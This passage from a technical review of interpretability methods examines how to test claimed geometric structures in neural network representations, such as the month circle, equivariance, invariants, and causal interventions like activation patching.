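Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on the associations between months. They edited the table of associations, setting every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but deleting real sentences would also change the months' associations with every other word in those sentences. They then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the erased associations.

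The circle survives because many other words vary with the seasons. "Ski" occurs with December more often than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The yearly wave therefore appears in the associations of much of the vocabulary, which gives it a large eigenvalue. In the simple theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce every entry of the table, including the new zeros, and the circle would disappear. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns, and the yearly wave is one of them.

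The size of the edit confirms this. It erases a 12-by-12 block, which is 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. Every entry lies between −2 and 2, so the edit can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. But the eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. With enough such words, the gaps between eigenvalues become much larger than the effect of the edit, and the leading eigenvectors barely change.

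Karkada and colleagues also tried a tiny vocabulary of the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no associations between months. The months came out in the right order, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. They had picked the seasonal words for their strong links to particular times of year, so the experiment shows that a few such words are enough. Words chosen at random also reduced the error, but more slowly.

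A researcher therefore can't rule out a statistical origin by filtering out the sentences that mention two months.

### Horseshoes in votes, genes and neurons

The horseshoe that Karkada and colleagues derived for calendar years had already appeared in an analysis of votes in the US House of Representatives. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) used the votes of 401 members on 669 questions in 2005. They defined the distance d between two members as roughly the share of votes on which the two members disagreed, then replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which compresses large distances. Multidimensional scaling of these distances gave two horseshoes, one for each party.

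They proved that this happens even if the members of a party are evenly spaced along a straight line. For positions x from 0 to 1, the first coordinate is close to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and the second to cos(6.39(x − ½)), apart from a constant. These are the same two waves as in the formula for years with σ = 2, written for a line half as long. The order of members along the curves was informative, since it mostly agreed with published ratings of how liberal they were, but the bend came from the way similarity decreased with distance.

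Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, found that PCA gives sines and cosines whenever genetic similarity falls with distance. Geneticists had long read such patterns, which appear as peaks and gradients in maps of human genetic variation, as traces of ancient migrations. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post about the paper, adds that the patterns also appear in greenish warblers. The post stresses that the migrations may still have happened, but that the maps are a poor way to detect them.

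In neuroscience, Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's 2023 work on "phantom oscillations". Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are copies of one signal shifted in time. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the second case with neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), each slightly early or late. For a small shift τ,

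z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the signal. PCA then finds a second component shaped like the slope, although there is only one signal. If we plot a bell curve against its own slope, we get a closed loop that starts and ends at zero. Methods that look specifically for rotation carry a similar risk. Dyer and Kording note that one of them, jPCA, has found rotations in data that contain none.

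### What the circle is evidence for

Unlike these artefacts, the month circle reflects a fact about the text, which is that December and January go together. Values along an open line would give a horseshoe in the first two components instead of a closed circle. A language model may well use the circle wherever it came from, and Karkada and colleagues expect that models do. Whether models calculate with it is a separate, causal question.

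Finding a circle is little evidence that a model calculates with it. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose researchers find a month circle in 95% of models that calculate with one, and in 90% of models that don't, because those models learned from the same kind of text. Finding a circle then multiplies the odds that a model calculates with it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

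### Baselines that contain the statistics

A baseline with shuffled month labels is too easy to beat. Shuffling destroys the resemblance between neighbouring months, so any embedding that reflects the seasons will do better. A better baseline keeps the suspected statistical cause and leaves out the mechanism the researcher wants to demonstrate.

Static word embeddings can help test whether the statistics of the data alone produce the structure found in a language model. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2, and took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors for about 39,600 places and 37,500 people. The static vectors explained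 50–59% of the variance in coordinates and 42–57% of the variance in year of death, compared with 88–91% for the Llama-2 probes.

Most of the language model's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Some also came from knowing which place or person a name refers to, which averaged word vectors can't show. When Barenholtz used static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, they matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and the smaller Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. This baseline tests only what probes can read, so it doesn't address evidence from interventions. It also gives only a minimum for what the data's statistics can produce, because a static vector averages over all the uses of a word. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) adds a control for context by comparing the agreement between language models'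 geometries in real contexts with their agreement in scrambled ones, as well as with Word2Vec and GloVe.

Retraining on altered text takes more compute but can identify the cause. *Convergent Evolution* treats the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 as a signal and looks for strong waves in it. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language model examined, in GloVe and fastText, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in the training text. The waves remained after retraining on text in which every number was replaced with one drawn at random according to those frequencies.

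The waves are also weak evidence that the last digit is readable. A transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, learned from the same text. A linear probe read the last digit well from the transformer's embeddings but only at chance from the LSTM's, although the LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10. This can happen if, for example, each number sits on a line at the sum of its last digit and the number formed by its other digits. The average position still rises with the last digit, which produces the wave, but 19, 28 and 37 all land on 10. For the transformer, replacing the numbers in the text at random also reduced the probe to chance, so the probe's success depended on the text around each number. An equivalent test for the calendar would replace each month in the training text with a random one. That would also erase the months' links to words like "skiing" and "beaches",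 so a circle that survived would need another explanation.

If an untrained network's random month vectors don't form a circle, we learn that training produced the circle, but not whether word statistics or arithmetic did. This comparison is more useful when the inputs are already arranged smoothly, such as images of a clock hand at different angles, because even random layers can preserve much of that arrangement.

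When the data are years, positions or neural recordings, a researcher can generate smooth surrogate data, which are random vectors whose similarity falls with distance at the measured rate but which have no other structure. The researcher then runs the same PCA and curve fitting on the real and surrogate data. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) goes further and builds the correction into the method for mapping genetic variation. Surrogates for the Wikipedia years would reproduce the horseshoe and its ripples, but not the kinks at the world wars.

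## How are claimed symmetries and invariants tested?

To test a claimed symmetry, a researcher transforms the input and checks whether the embedding changes by the matching transformation. A close match is not enough, because an embedding that is the same for every input matches exactly, and one that has lost most of the information in its input can still satisfy every group law. Claims about invariants and polynomial relations have a similar weakness, since a flexible enough search will always find some quantity that stays constant.

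### The equivariance error

If an embedding f is equivariant, f(gx) equals ρ(g)f(x) for every input x and every group element g. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the squared distance between the two sides as one of the simplest measures of failure. Its size depends on the scale of the embedding, so it needs to be divided by how much the embedding varies:

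error(g) = average of ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here f̄ is the mean embedding. An error of 0 is a perfect match. Someone who ignored x and always guessed f̄ would score about 1, so a fitted ρ(g) is informative only if it scores well below that. If we pair each f(gx) with the embedding of an unrelated input, and ρ(g) is a rotation about the mean, the score is about 2, because both vectors vary. (A network that multiplies group elements can have a separate action for each side of the product, and each needs its own test.)

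The average error can be small even when a symmetry fails locally. If July moves 5° towards August on the calendar circle, a rotation by 30° still has an average error of only 0.0013, all of it from the steps into and out of July. The worst step is therefore worth reporting as well as the average.

### Fitting a one-month rotation

Usually nobody knows ρ(g) in advance, so the researcher estimates it. For the months, this means choosing the matrix R that minimises the sum of

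‖e(m + 1) − R e(m)‖²

over some of the steps from one month to the next. In the plane, R has four entries, and the steps from January to February and from February to March give four equations, which is just enough. On the calendar circle the answer is a rotation by 30°, and it predicts the other ten steps correctly.

If the months are placed on the circle in alphabetical order instead, the same two steps again determine a matrix that fits both exactly. But this matrix sends March to (0.13, 3.23), while April is at (0.87, 0.50). The predicted point is more than three times as far from the centre as any month. Applying the matrix twelve times stretches some vectors by a factor of more than 100,000.

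If a matrix R represents a step of one month, it must satisfy R¹² = I, where I is the identity matrix, and R⁵R⁹ = R², because moving nine months and then five reaches the same month as moving two. These conditions are equivalent for any invertible R, since R⁵R⁹ is always R¹⁴. An independent test of composition needs a separately fitted matrix for each number of months. We could fit ρ(5) to the steps from January to June and February to July, ρ(9) to those from March to December and April to January, and ρ(2) to those from May to July and June to August. If the structure is real, ρ(5)ρ(9) and ρ(2) will both take August to October, although none of the fits started from August. For a group in which order matters, such as the turns and reflections of a square, the test should check the products in both orders.

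If a matrix R is fitted to map each month to the next, it is worth testing whether R¹² returns every month to its starting point, because real fits are approximate and repetition magnifies their errors. An exact fit would pass automatically. A rotation by 31° instead of 30° is off by less than 2% of the radius after one step and by 21% after twelve. Noise also causes errors that grow with repetition. Suppose we fit R to pairs of individual sentences, and each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise in the inputs makes the least-squares matrix too small, here 0.98 times the true rotation, so R¹² places every month at 79% of its proper distance from the centre. Averaging over many sentences before fitting removes most of this shrinkage. Restricting R to rotations and reflections (a Procrustes fit) removes all of it, but would wrongly reject months that lie on a thin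 ellipse.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a matrix that maps each month's vector exactly to the next is not evidence of cyclic structure. If the twelve vectors are linearly independent, such a matrix exists for any ordering of the months, and its twelfth power returns each vector to its start. The researcher should either leave some of the twelve steps out of the fit and test the matrix on them, or project onto the few dimensions that the claim is about, choosing those dimensions without using the steps to be tested. The researcher should then repeat the same procedure with the months shuffled.

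### Transformations outside the training range

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, tested whether a learned matrix can represent transformations absent from its training data. They placed handwritten digits on random checkerboard backgrounds and rotated them in steps of 36°, so that ten steps make a full turn. A linear encoder mapped each image to 70 numbers, and a 70 × 70 matrix φ, learned at the same time, represented one step. Training used only angles from −72° to 72°. The loss was lower when the embeddings of two views of the same digit matched after each was turned back by the right power of φ. It also penalised the distance between φ⁷⁰ and the identity, a condition that a true ten-step rotation satisfies but that doesn't specify the number ten.

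When Dinh and Deny supplied the angle, the network classified 95–96% of digits correctly at every angle, including a half turn. Without φ, the same encoder and classifier were 74–79% accurate inside the training range and 25–32% accurate outside it. When the network had to infer the angle by comparing embeddings with a reference set, accuracy was 85–89%.

Powers of φ compose with one another automatically, so the test is whether φ⁵ undoes a real half turn. Two separate operators don't automatically compose this way. In another experiment, Dinh and Deny trained one operator on horizontal shifts and another on vertical shifts, without training on combined shifts, and accuracy stayed high for most combinations.

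For horizontal shifts alone, the learned operator's accuracy fell from about 96% within the training range to 84% at the largest shifts. Dinh and Deny acknowledge that no theory predicts how far beyond the training range such an operator can be trusted. Classification accuracy is also a lenient test, because a classifier can still label a digit correctly when its embedding is somewhat out of place. A stricter test would compare φ⁵f(x) directly with the embedding of the digit turned by 180° in the other direction, since φ⁵ represents a half turn and both directions give the same image.

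### Passing without the structure

An embedding that sends every month to the same point is perfectly invariant. It is also perfectly equivariant if ρ(k) is the identity for every k, and the composition law holds because the identity times itself is the identity. The normalised error reveals the problem, since it becomes 0 divided by 0 when the embedding doesn't vary. A researcher should therefore report how much the embedding varies between months and compare this with the noise, for example by checking that embeddings of different months differ more than embeddings of different sentences about the same month.

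Variation isn't enough either. Assign −1 to the odd-numbered months and 1 to the even-numbered ones, and let R be multiplication by −1:

e(m) = (−1)ᵐ,  ρ(k) = (−1)ᵏ

The equivariance error is exactly zero, R¹² = 1, and ρ(5)ρ(9) = (−1)(−1) = 1 = ρ(2). The code respects addition, but it gives January, March and every other odd-numbered month the same value.

A representation is faithful if different group elements always get different matrices, so one that gives "two months later" the same matrix as "zero months later" is not faithful. If R is the matrix for "one month later" and R¹² = I, it is enough to check that neither R⁴ nor R⁶ is the identity, because any cycle shorter than twelve would have a length that divides 4 or 6. On the calendar circle, R⁴ is a 120° turn and R⁶ is a half turn, so both are far from the identity. The second sine-cosine pair in Karkada and colleagues' formula for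 month vectors turns by 60° a month, so R⁶ is the identity and that pair alone can't distinguish January from July.

An embedding can have a faithful representation of the group and still lose other information about the input. For example, an embedding of rotated digits could record only the angle of each image. It would rotate correctly through all ten positions, but a 3 and a 7 at the same angle would have the same embedding.

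### Measuring symmetry that nobody built in

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), Lenc and Vedaldi proposed several empirical tests of these properties in image networks. According to *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), in one test they transformed the input image and fitted, for each layer, an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) from the original activations to the new ones. A map close to the identity indicates that the layer is nearly invariant.

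Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoided the fitting by specifying in advance how the output should change. They transform the input by a tiny amount t, undo the expected change in the output, and measure how fast the result moves:

the rate of change, at t = 0, of ρ_out(t)⁻¹ f(ρ_in(t)x)

One test of a continuous symmetry transforms the input, applies the learned map f, and then undoes the transformation on the output. If f is equivariant, the result doesn't change as the transformation varies. The Lie derivative measures how fast the result changes as the transformation moves away from the identity. The average squared length of this derivative, divided by the number of outputs, is the local equivariance error. The derivative is also a sum of contributions from the layers, which shows which layers break the symmetry.

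Gruver and colleagues measured the equivariance of 410 image classifiers. Convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers of the same accuracy, even though they are valued for their built-in response to shifts. Much of the error came from aliasing. An image with a limited number of pixels can't represent very fine patterns, so they appear as coarser ones. When the image shifts, these coarser patterns move by the wrong amount and sometimes in the wrong direction.

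The choice of ρ_out matters a great deal. Schlesinger and colleagues trained networks on sets of points in the plane and compared the Lie derivative with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarity matrices of the original and transformed inputs. CKA is 1 if the centred matrices are equal up to an overall scale. In both columns below, lower values should mean more equivariance.

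| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained on rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated copies | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative error ranks the networks in almost the reverse of the correct order. It divides the rate at which the feature vector changes as the input rotates by the vector's length, so features that stay fixed have zero error. The exactly equivariant network has an error of 1 because its features rotate at the same rate as the input and so move by their own length per radian. The untrained network has a low error because its features are nearly constant, with a gradient more than 700 times smaller than those of the other networks. The error doesn't distinguish this near-collapse from symmetry because it divides by the full length of the feature vector instead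 of by its variation around the mean.

CKA doesn't need ρ_out, because rotating or reflecting all the embeddings together leaves their similarities unchanged. A related measure, normalised mutual information, depends only on how well the original and transformed outputs determine each other. Schlesinger and colleagues used it to test a filter that detects horizontal changes in brightness on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels. A half turn swaps left and right, so it reverses the sign of the filter's output. The half turn received the maximum score of 1, whereas a test based on the output rotating without changing sign would have reported a large error. Quarter turns scored 0.195.

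Neither measure can prove equivariance. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance (for CKA, if ρ_out consists of rotations and reflections), but a score of 1 doesn't identify the transformation. A mutual information score of 1 also doesn't show that the transformation is linear, so it can't support a claim about matrices. When Schlesinger and colleagues added squared outputs to an exactly equivariant filter, the mutual information score stayed at 1, but the best affine maps left an error of about 0.7, compared with 1.0 for shuffled pairs. The symmetry acted nonlinearly on these features, so they did not carry a group representation.

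### When the inputs change

A network can look symmetric on familiar inputs without having learned a rule that extends to others. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained one network on digits in all four quarter-turn orientations and built invariance to these rotations into another. The two had almost the same accuracy, 94.0% and 94.6%. The researchers then computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, and rotated them back to a common orientation. The similarity between maps was 1.00 for the network with built-in invariance but only 0.17 for the other, which had learned separate features for each orientation. That network's invariance also degraded quickly when the input distribution changed.

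A penalty on changes in the output raised the similarity to 0.95 but cut accuracy to 87.9%. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a mild form of collapse. In a linear network, minimising this penalty shrinks the weights that respond to the difference between an image and its rotated copy, and never increases the network's greatest sensitivity to any input. In their experiments, the penalty also made nonlinear networks less sensitive to all changes in the image, including those that help to identify the digit.

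Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether a network trained on most digits at every angle could recognize another digit at an angle missing from its training data. For example, they trained networks on every digit at eight angles, except that they left out all upright 5s. Three common kinds of network did much worse on the missing angle than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Adding more angles did help, because the digit at the nearest training angles then looked more like it did at the missing one.

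Their theory, which treats very wide networks as similarity-based regression, explains both results. A network succeeds if an unseen pose resembles other poses of the same digit more than it resembles different digits. It interpolates between examples rather than applying a rotation. A test that withholds one angle between two close neighbours will therefore overestimate what the network has learned. Withholding a wide range of angles is more informative.

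Gruver and colleagues found the same weakness in large pretrained models, whose equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images and higher still on medical images unlike either. Building the symmetry into the network avoids this problem if the task has that symmetry. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports an experiment on a synthetic prediction task, with training data from a limited range of orientations. A rotation-equivariant network had a relative error below 0.002 at every orientation, while a larger unconstrained network's error rose from 0.032 within the training range to as much as 3.41 outside it.

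### Structure that an equivariant code hides

A network can pass every test of equivariance and still produce embeddings that look like noise. *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* (Hansen, Calissano and Feragen, 2024) studies a network that encodes small molecules. Listing a molecule's atoms in a different order doesn't change the molecule, but it reorders the coordinates of its embedding. The same molecule might therefore appear as both (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3), which are 2.45 apart.

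Hansen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of equivariant embeddings of molecules and found no apparent relation to the molecules' chemical properties. They then sorted each embedding's coordinates from smallest to largest, which makes it invariant to the order of the atoms. Clear patterns appeared in the plot, and predictions of molecular properties from nearest neighbours improved. Sorting doesn't apply to rotated handwritten digits, so for those they used random linear projections that are invariant under rotation, and the digit classes separated in the plot. Failing to find clusters or a simple shape in an equivariant embedding is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

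The choice of projection matters because some invariant projections discard more information than others. Sorting loses only the order of the coordinates, and the distance between two sorted vectors is the smallest distance that any reordering could give. Averaging the coordinates is also invariant but loses more, since (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2) have the same average. Replacing every embedding with zero is invariant too, but it loses all the information.

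Mathematicians call a set of invariants separating if two inputs have the same values only when some group element carries one to the other. For triangles that may be moved, turned or flipped over, the three side lengths (listed in order of size) are separating. The perimeter is not, because it is 12 both for sides of 3, 4 and 5 and for sides of 4, 4 and 4. Requiring separation rules out invariants that pass an invariance test only because they discard too much information, much as requiring faithfulness rules out representations that discard too much.

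Dym and Gortler (2023), in *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning*, proved that 2D + 1 randomly chosen invariants will almost certainly distinguish every pair of inputs that no group element connects, where D is the dimension of the data. They assumed that the invariants come from a continuous family defined by reasonably simple formulas, and that for each such pair, at least one member of the family distinguishes the two inputs. For 1,024 unordered points in three dimensions, D is 3,072, so 6,145 invariants are enough, while a standard list of polynomial invariants has more than 180 million. Each of the 6,145 can be computed by measuring how far each point lies along a random direction, sorting the results and taking a random weighted sum.

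With only D + 1 invariants, separation can fail on an exceptional set of inputs of lower dimension. Real data often have low dimension too and could lie entirely in that set. The theorem also concerns exact equality, and two different inputs can have invariants too close to tell apart under noise. A practical test is to take pairs that no group element connects and check that their invariants differ by more than repeated measurements of the same input do.

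### Polynomial relations from samples

An equation such as x² + y² = 1 for the months is an invariant of the embeddings, and a researcher may want to discover it instead of guessing it. The vanishing ideal of a set of points is the set of all polynomials that equal zero at every point. To look for its members up to degree two in the plane, we evaluate the six monomials 1, x, y, x², xy and y² at each month and search for a weighted sum that is zero at every month. For the calendar circle, the only such sum is x² + y² − 1, apart from its multiples.

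If we allow degree four, there are fifteen monomials but still only twelve months. With fifteen unknown weights and only twelve equations, any twelve points satisfy at least three independent relations. The problem gets much worse in more dimensions. Pelleriti, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Latent Manifolds in Neural Networks via Vanishing Ideals*, reduced image embeddings to 128 dimensions, where there are 8,385 monomials of degree two or less. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has 5,000 training images per class, so the embeddings of each class would satisfy at least 3,385 independent quadratic equations exactly, even if they were random.

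Pelleriti and colleagues point out that the exact vanishing ideal describes only the sample, because the sample points are the only points where all its polynomials are zero. Researchers therefore look for polynomials that nearly vanish on the sample, with an average squared value below a tolerance ψ. They require the leading monomial to have a coefficient of 1, because otherwise any polynomial could meet the tolerance if multiplied by a small enough number.

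This rule alone doesn't make the tolerance meaningful. Suppose the coordinates have a typical size of 0.5. A product of five of them then has a typical size of 0.03 and a squared value of about 0.001. This is far below the tolerance of 0.1 that Pelleriti and colleagues used, so the monomial passes because its factors are small. A tolerance should therefore be judged against the value the same polynomial takes on comparison points of the same scale.

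The ideal generated by nearly vanishing polynomials can also include polynomials that don't nearly vanish. If some data lie close to x = 1, then x − 1 and x − 1.01 both nearly vanish on them. An ideal that contains both also contains their difference, the constant 0.01, and every multiple of it. It therefore contains every polynomial and gives no information about the data. Pelleriti and colleagues avoid this by keeping only polynomials that nearly vanish on one class of images but not on the others. Most of the relations they found described the whole dataset rather than a particular class.

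The researchers replaced the later layers of image classifiers with the selected polynomials. A ResNet-34 that kept about half of its original layers classified 74.03% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 74.75% for the full network. As a control, they used the same number of randomly chosen monomials, which generally did worse but did about as well at some of the points where the network was cut. So the selected monomials carry useful information about the classes. But the researchers retrained the coefficients to improve classification, so this accuracy doesn't show that the final polynomials still vanish on the embeddings.

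The direct check is to fit a relation to some embeddings and measure its residual on others. Any five months lie on some degree-two curve, but if that curve also passes through the other seven, that is evidence of a circle. A comparison set with the same mean and covariance shows how small the residual would be without the relation. The check ignores the order of the months, so it can't replace the test of R.

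### Recovering an invariant as a formula

In other cases, a network computes an unknown invariant of its inputs and the researcher wants a formula for it. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, trained Siamese networks, which apply the same encoder to several inputs and compare the embeddings. In one experiment, the inputs were a random matrix A, a transformed copy MAM⁻¹ and an unrelated matrix. The loss pulled the first two embeddings together and pushed the third away. This imposed invariance under the transformation but did not specify which invariant the network would learn. Two candidates are the determinant and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries).

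The encoder's output was a single number f(A). Even if the network has learned the trace t, f need not equal t. It could be t³ + t, which separates matrices with different traces equally well. In general f(A) = φ(g(A)), where g is the concept and φ is an invertible relabelling of its values. By the chain rule,

∇f(A) = φ′(g(A)) ∇g(A)

The factor φ′ is a single number, so it changes the gradient's length but not the line it lies along. For a 2 × 2 matrix with entries A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁ and A₂₂, the gradient of the trace is (1, 0, 0, 1), and the gradient of t³ + t, where t is the trace, is the same vector multiplied by 3t² + 1. The determinant has a different gradient, (A₂₂, −A₂₁, −A₁₂, A₁₁). Patel and Wetzel scaled the network's gradients to length 1 and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate formulas, to find a short expression whose gradients point the same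 way.

The method can identify a concept only up to a relabelling, because dividing by the gradient's length discards φ′, and with it which scale the network uses. For an object on a spring, the search found v² + x², which is twice the energy. Both expressions rank and group the states in the same way, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperatures.

Patel and Wetzel report finding the correct expression in all twelve of their experiments, including angular momentum and the spacetime interval of special relativity. Their networks tended to learn the trace rather than the determinant. To recover the determinant, Patel and Wetzel gave all the matrices in each comparison the same trace, so the trace could not distinguish them. Without such a control, a network could learn a combination of the two, such as the squared trace minus four times the determinant, which is also invariant.

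The search returns a list of formulas that trade accuracy against length. Patel and Wetzel chose the one closest to the known answer, which isn't possible when the law is unknown. They note that the right formula often appears where the error drops most steeply, but that is a rule of thumb. In one experiment, the conserved quantity was proportional to v² + x² + x⁴/2, and the list also included a version with exp(x²) in place of the terms in x. Apart from a constant, the two differ by only 0.003 at x = 0.5, but at x = 2 the terms in x total 12 in the first and 53.6 in the second. Checking gradients on a wider range of inputs can separate such candidates if the network was trained on that range too. Some of Patel and Wetzel's networks had themselves learned only a polynomial approximation of the invariant, and the researchers corrected this by widening the range of the training data.

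## How can an intervention show that a model uses a structure?

To show that a model uses a structure, and doesn't just contain it, a researcher has to change the structure during a run and check that the output changes as the claimed structure predicts. The result is strong evidence only if rival accounts predict a different output and the change doesn't itself create the effect.

### Predictions that differ

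Suppose a language model correctly answers June when asked which month is two months after April, and March when asked which month is five months after October. At some layer, a researcher copies the two coordinates of the supposed month circle from the October run into the April run, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The new answer depends on what those coordinates represent.

| What the two coordinates carry | Predicted answer |
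|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | June |
| The starting month | December |
| The number of months to add | September |
| The finished answer | March |

The choice of prompts matters because if both had asked for two months later, the result would have been December whether the plane carried the starting month or the finished answer.

Even with these prompts, December would not show that the model adds by rotating. A network that uses the circle only to identify the month, then looks up the sum in a memorised table, gives December too. To separate these accounts, we need another prediction. If the model also stores the number of months as an angle and adds the two angles, then turning the month forward by 15° and the shift back by 15° should leave the answer unchanged. A lookup table gives no reason to expect that. (Networks trained to multiply group elements raise the same problem, since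 several accounts can predict the same result.)

Knowing a structure's shape isn't enough to predict how an intervention will change the model's behavior. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose activations trace a curve as the wrist turns. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the wrist turned the opposite way. The curve seems to encode the model's estimate of the current angle, so the model corrected for a rotation that hadn't happened.

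### Ablation and noise

If ablating the coordinates lowers accuracy, something in them matters, but the drop doesn't show what they encode, because almost any account of their content would predict it. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still use the coordinates and have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that some components of language models stay inactive until an earlier component fails, then perform its function.

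Researchers can add noise to a subspace to vary the amount of damage and compare one subspace with another. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise inside the subspace they had fitted to dates in the first layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, at the last token of each date. Accuracy fell steadily from about 80% as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two of the layer's 3,072 dimensions. Noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

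This control is easy to pass because, on average, only 2/3,072 (0.07%) of the noise in a random plane falls in any particular other plane. Random planes would therefore look harmless whatever shape the dates formed. The comparison shows that the fitted subspace holds date information the model needs, but not that the circular arrangement matters, because noise would blur the dates just as badly if they lay on the circle in a scrambled order. A harder control would add noise along other directions in which the activations vary as much, or in a subspace fitted to scrambled dates.

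### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention, another name for patching, can replace just one part of an activation, as in the example with April and October. Let h_target be the activation in the run we are changing and h_source the activation in the other run. Let R be a matrix that rotates the activation space so that the subspace of interest becomes the first k coordinates, and let D be a diagonal matrix with ones in the first k places and zeros elsewhere. The new activation is

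ĥ = Rᵀ[(I − D)R h_target + D R h_source]

R rotates both activations, D keeps the first k coordinates of the source, I − D keeps the other coordinates of the target, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a more general version in which R can be any invertible matrix. If the subspace is a single direction v of length 1, the formula becomes

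ĥ = h_target + [v · (h_source − h_target)] v

To score many swaps, researchers write their hypothesis as an algorithm with named intermediate values, such as the starting month and the number of months to add. They swap one of these values between two prompts in the algorithm, swap the corresponding subspace in the network, and compare the algorithm's answer with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the answers match. It needs a baseline because some swaps don't change the correct answer. For example, if both prompts start from April, the answers will match even if the subspace doesn't encode the starting month.

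Usually nobody knows R. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a value of k, draws pairs of inputs, and computes the algorithm's answer c after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to minimise the average of

−log p(c | target input, ĥ)

where p is the probability that the network gives to c after the swap. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. The search rewards any subspace that produces the desired answers, whether or not the model normally uses it.

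### Recombining two family trees

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) swapped whole activations, so they didn't need to learn a subspace. They gave language models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about the people in them. A second description had the same form but different names: Daisy has a daughter Eve, and Eve has a daughter Fiona. In every layer, they replaced the first description's vectors at the first "Beth" with the second description's vectors at the first "Eve". They called the resulting set of activations a mosaic and held it fixed while asking the model questions.

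The experiment compared two accounts of how a model stores a relationship. According to attribute tagging, the vectors at "Eve" carry the attribute "has mother Daisy", so the model should answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. According to identity-structure binding, the model represents family roles separately from names and attaches a name to each role. Eve should then take over Beth's role, so the model should answer that Eve's mother is Alice.

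The models answered Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although Beth was still Carol's mother in the second half of the description. This rules out the simpler explanation that the model just stores the words in order, because the recombined text would not mention a daughter of Eve's. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern across 11 models and 14 kinds of problem, including age comparisons and biological interactions, whenever the model could do the original task.

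They also tested an algebraic claim, that the vector for a name n in a role s is approximately a sum:

a(n, s) ≈ name(n) + role(s)

If a name's vectors are the sum of a part for the name and a part for its role, subtracting its vectors in one role from its vectors in another cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. Researchers computed this difference, then added it to one person's vectors and subtracted it from another's in a description with different names. In most models and settings, the answers changed as if the two people had swapped roles.

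Another mosaic tested whether the models place everyone in one global coordinate system. In such a system, each relationship would be a transformation, such as a rotation, and the models would apply the transformations in sequence as they read. Carol's vector would then give her position relative to Alice, much as a month's angle gives its position in the year. Alternatively, the models could store only the pairwise links, from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and combine them when asked.

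To tell these apart, Qin and colleagues used a second description in which Beth is Alice's mother instead of her daughter, so Carol is Alice's sister. They took the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from this description and put them into the original one. The model's output should then be that Carol is Alice's sister if those vectors held Carol's global position, or still Alice's granddaughter if they held only her link to Beth.

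The models mostly answered granddaughter, so they relied mainly on pairwise links. In some conditions, most clearly with family trees, the answers shifted towards the global prediction and sometimes nearly matched it. Qin and colleagues don't know why. Their result is evidence against the idea that models generally represent relationships from a prompt as geometric transformations that compose, but some models may do so for some questions.

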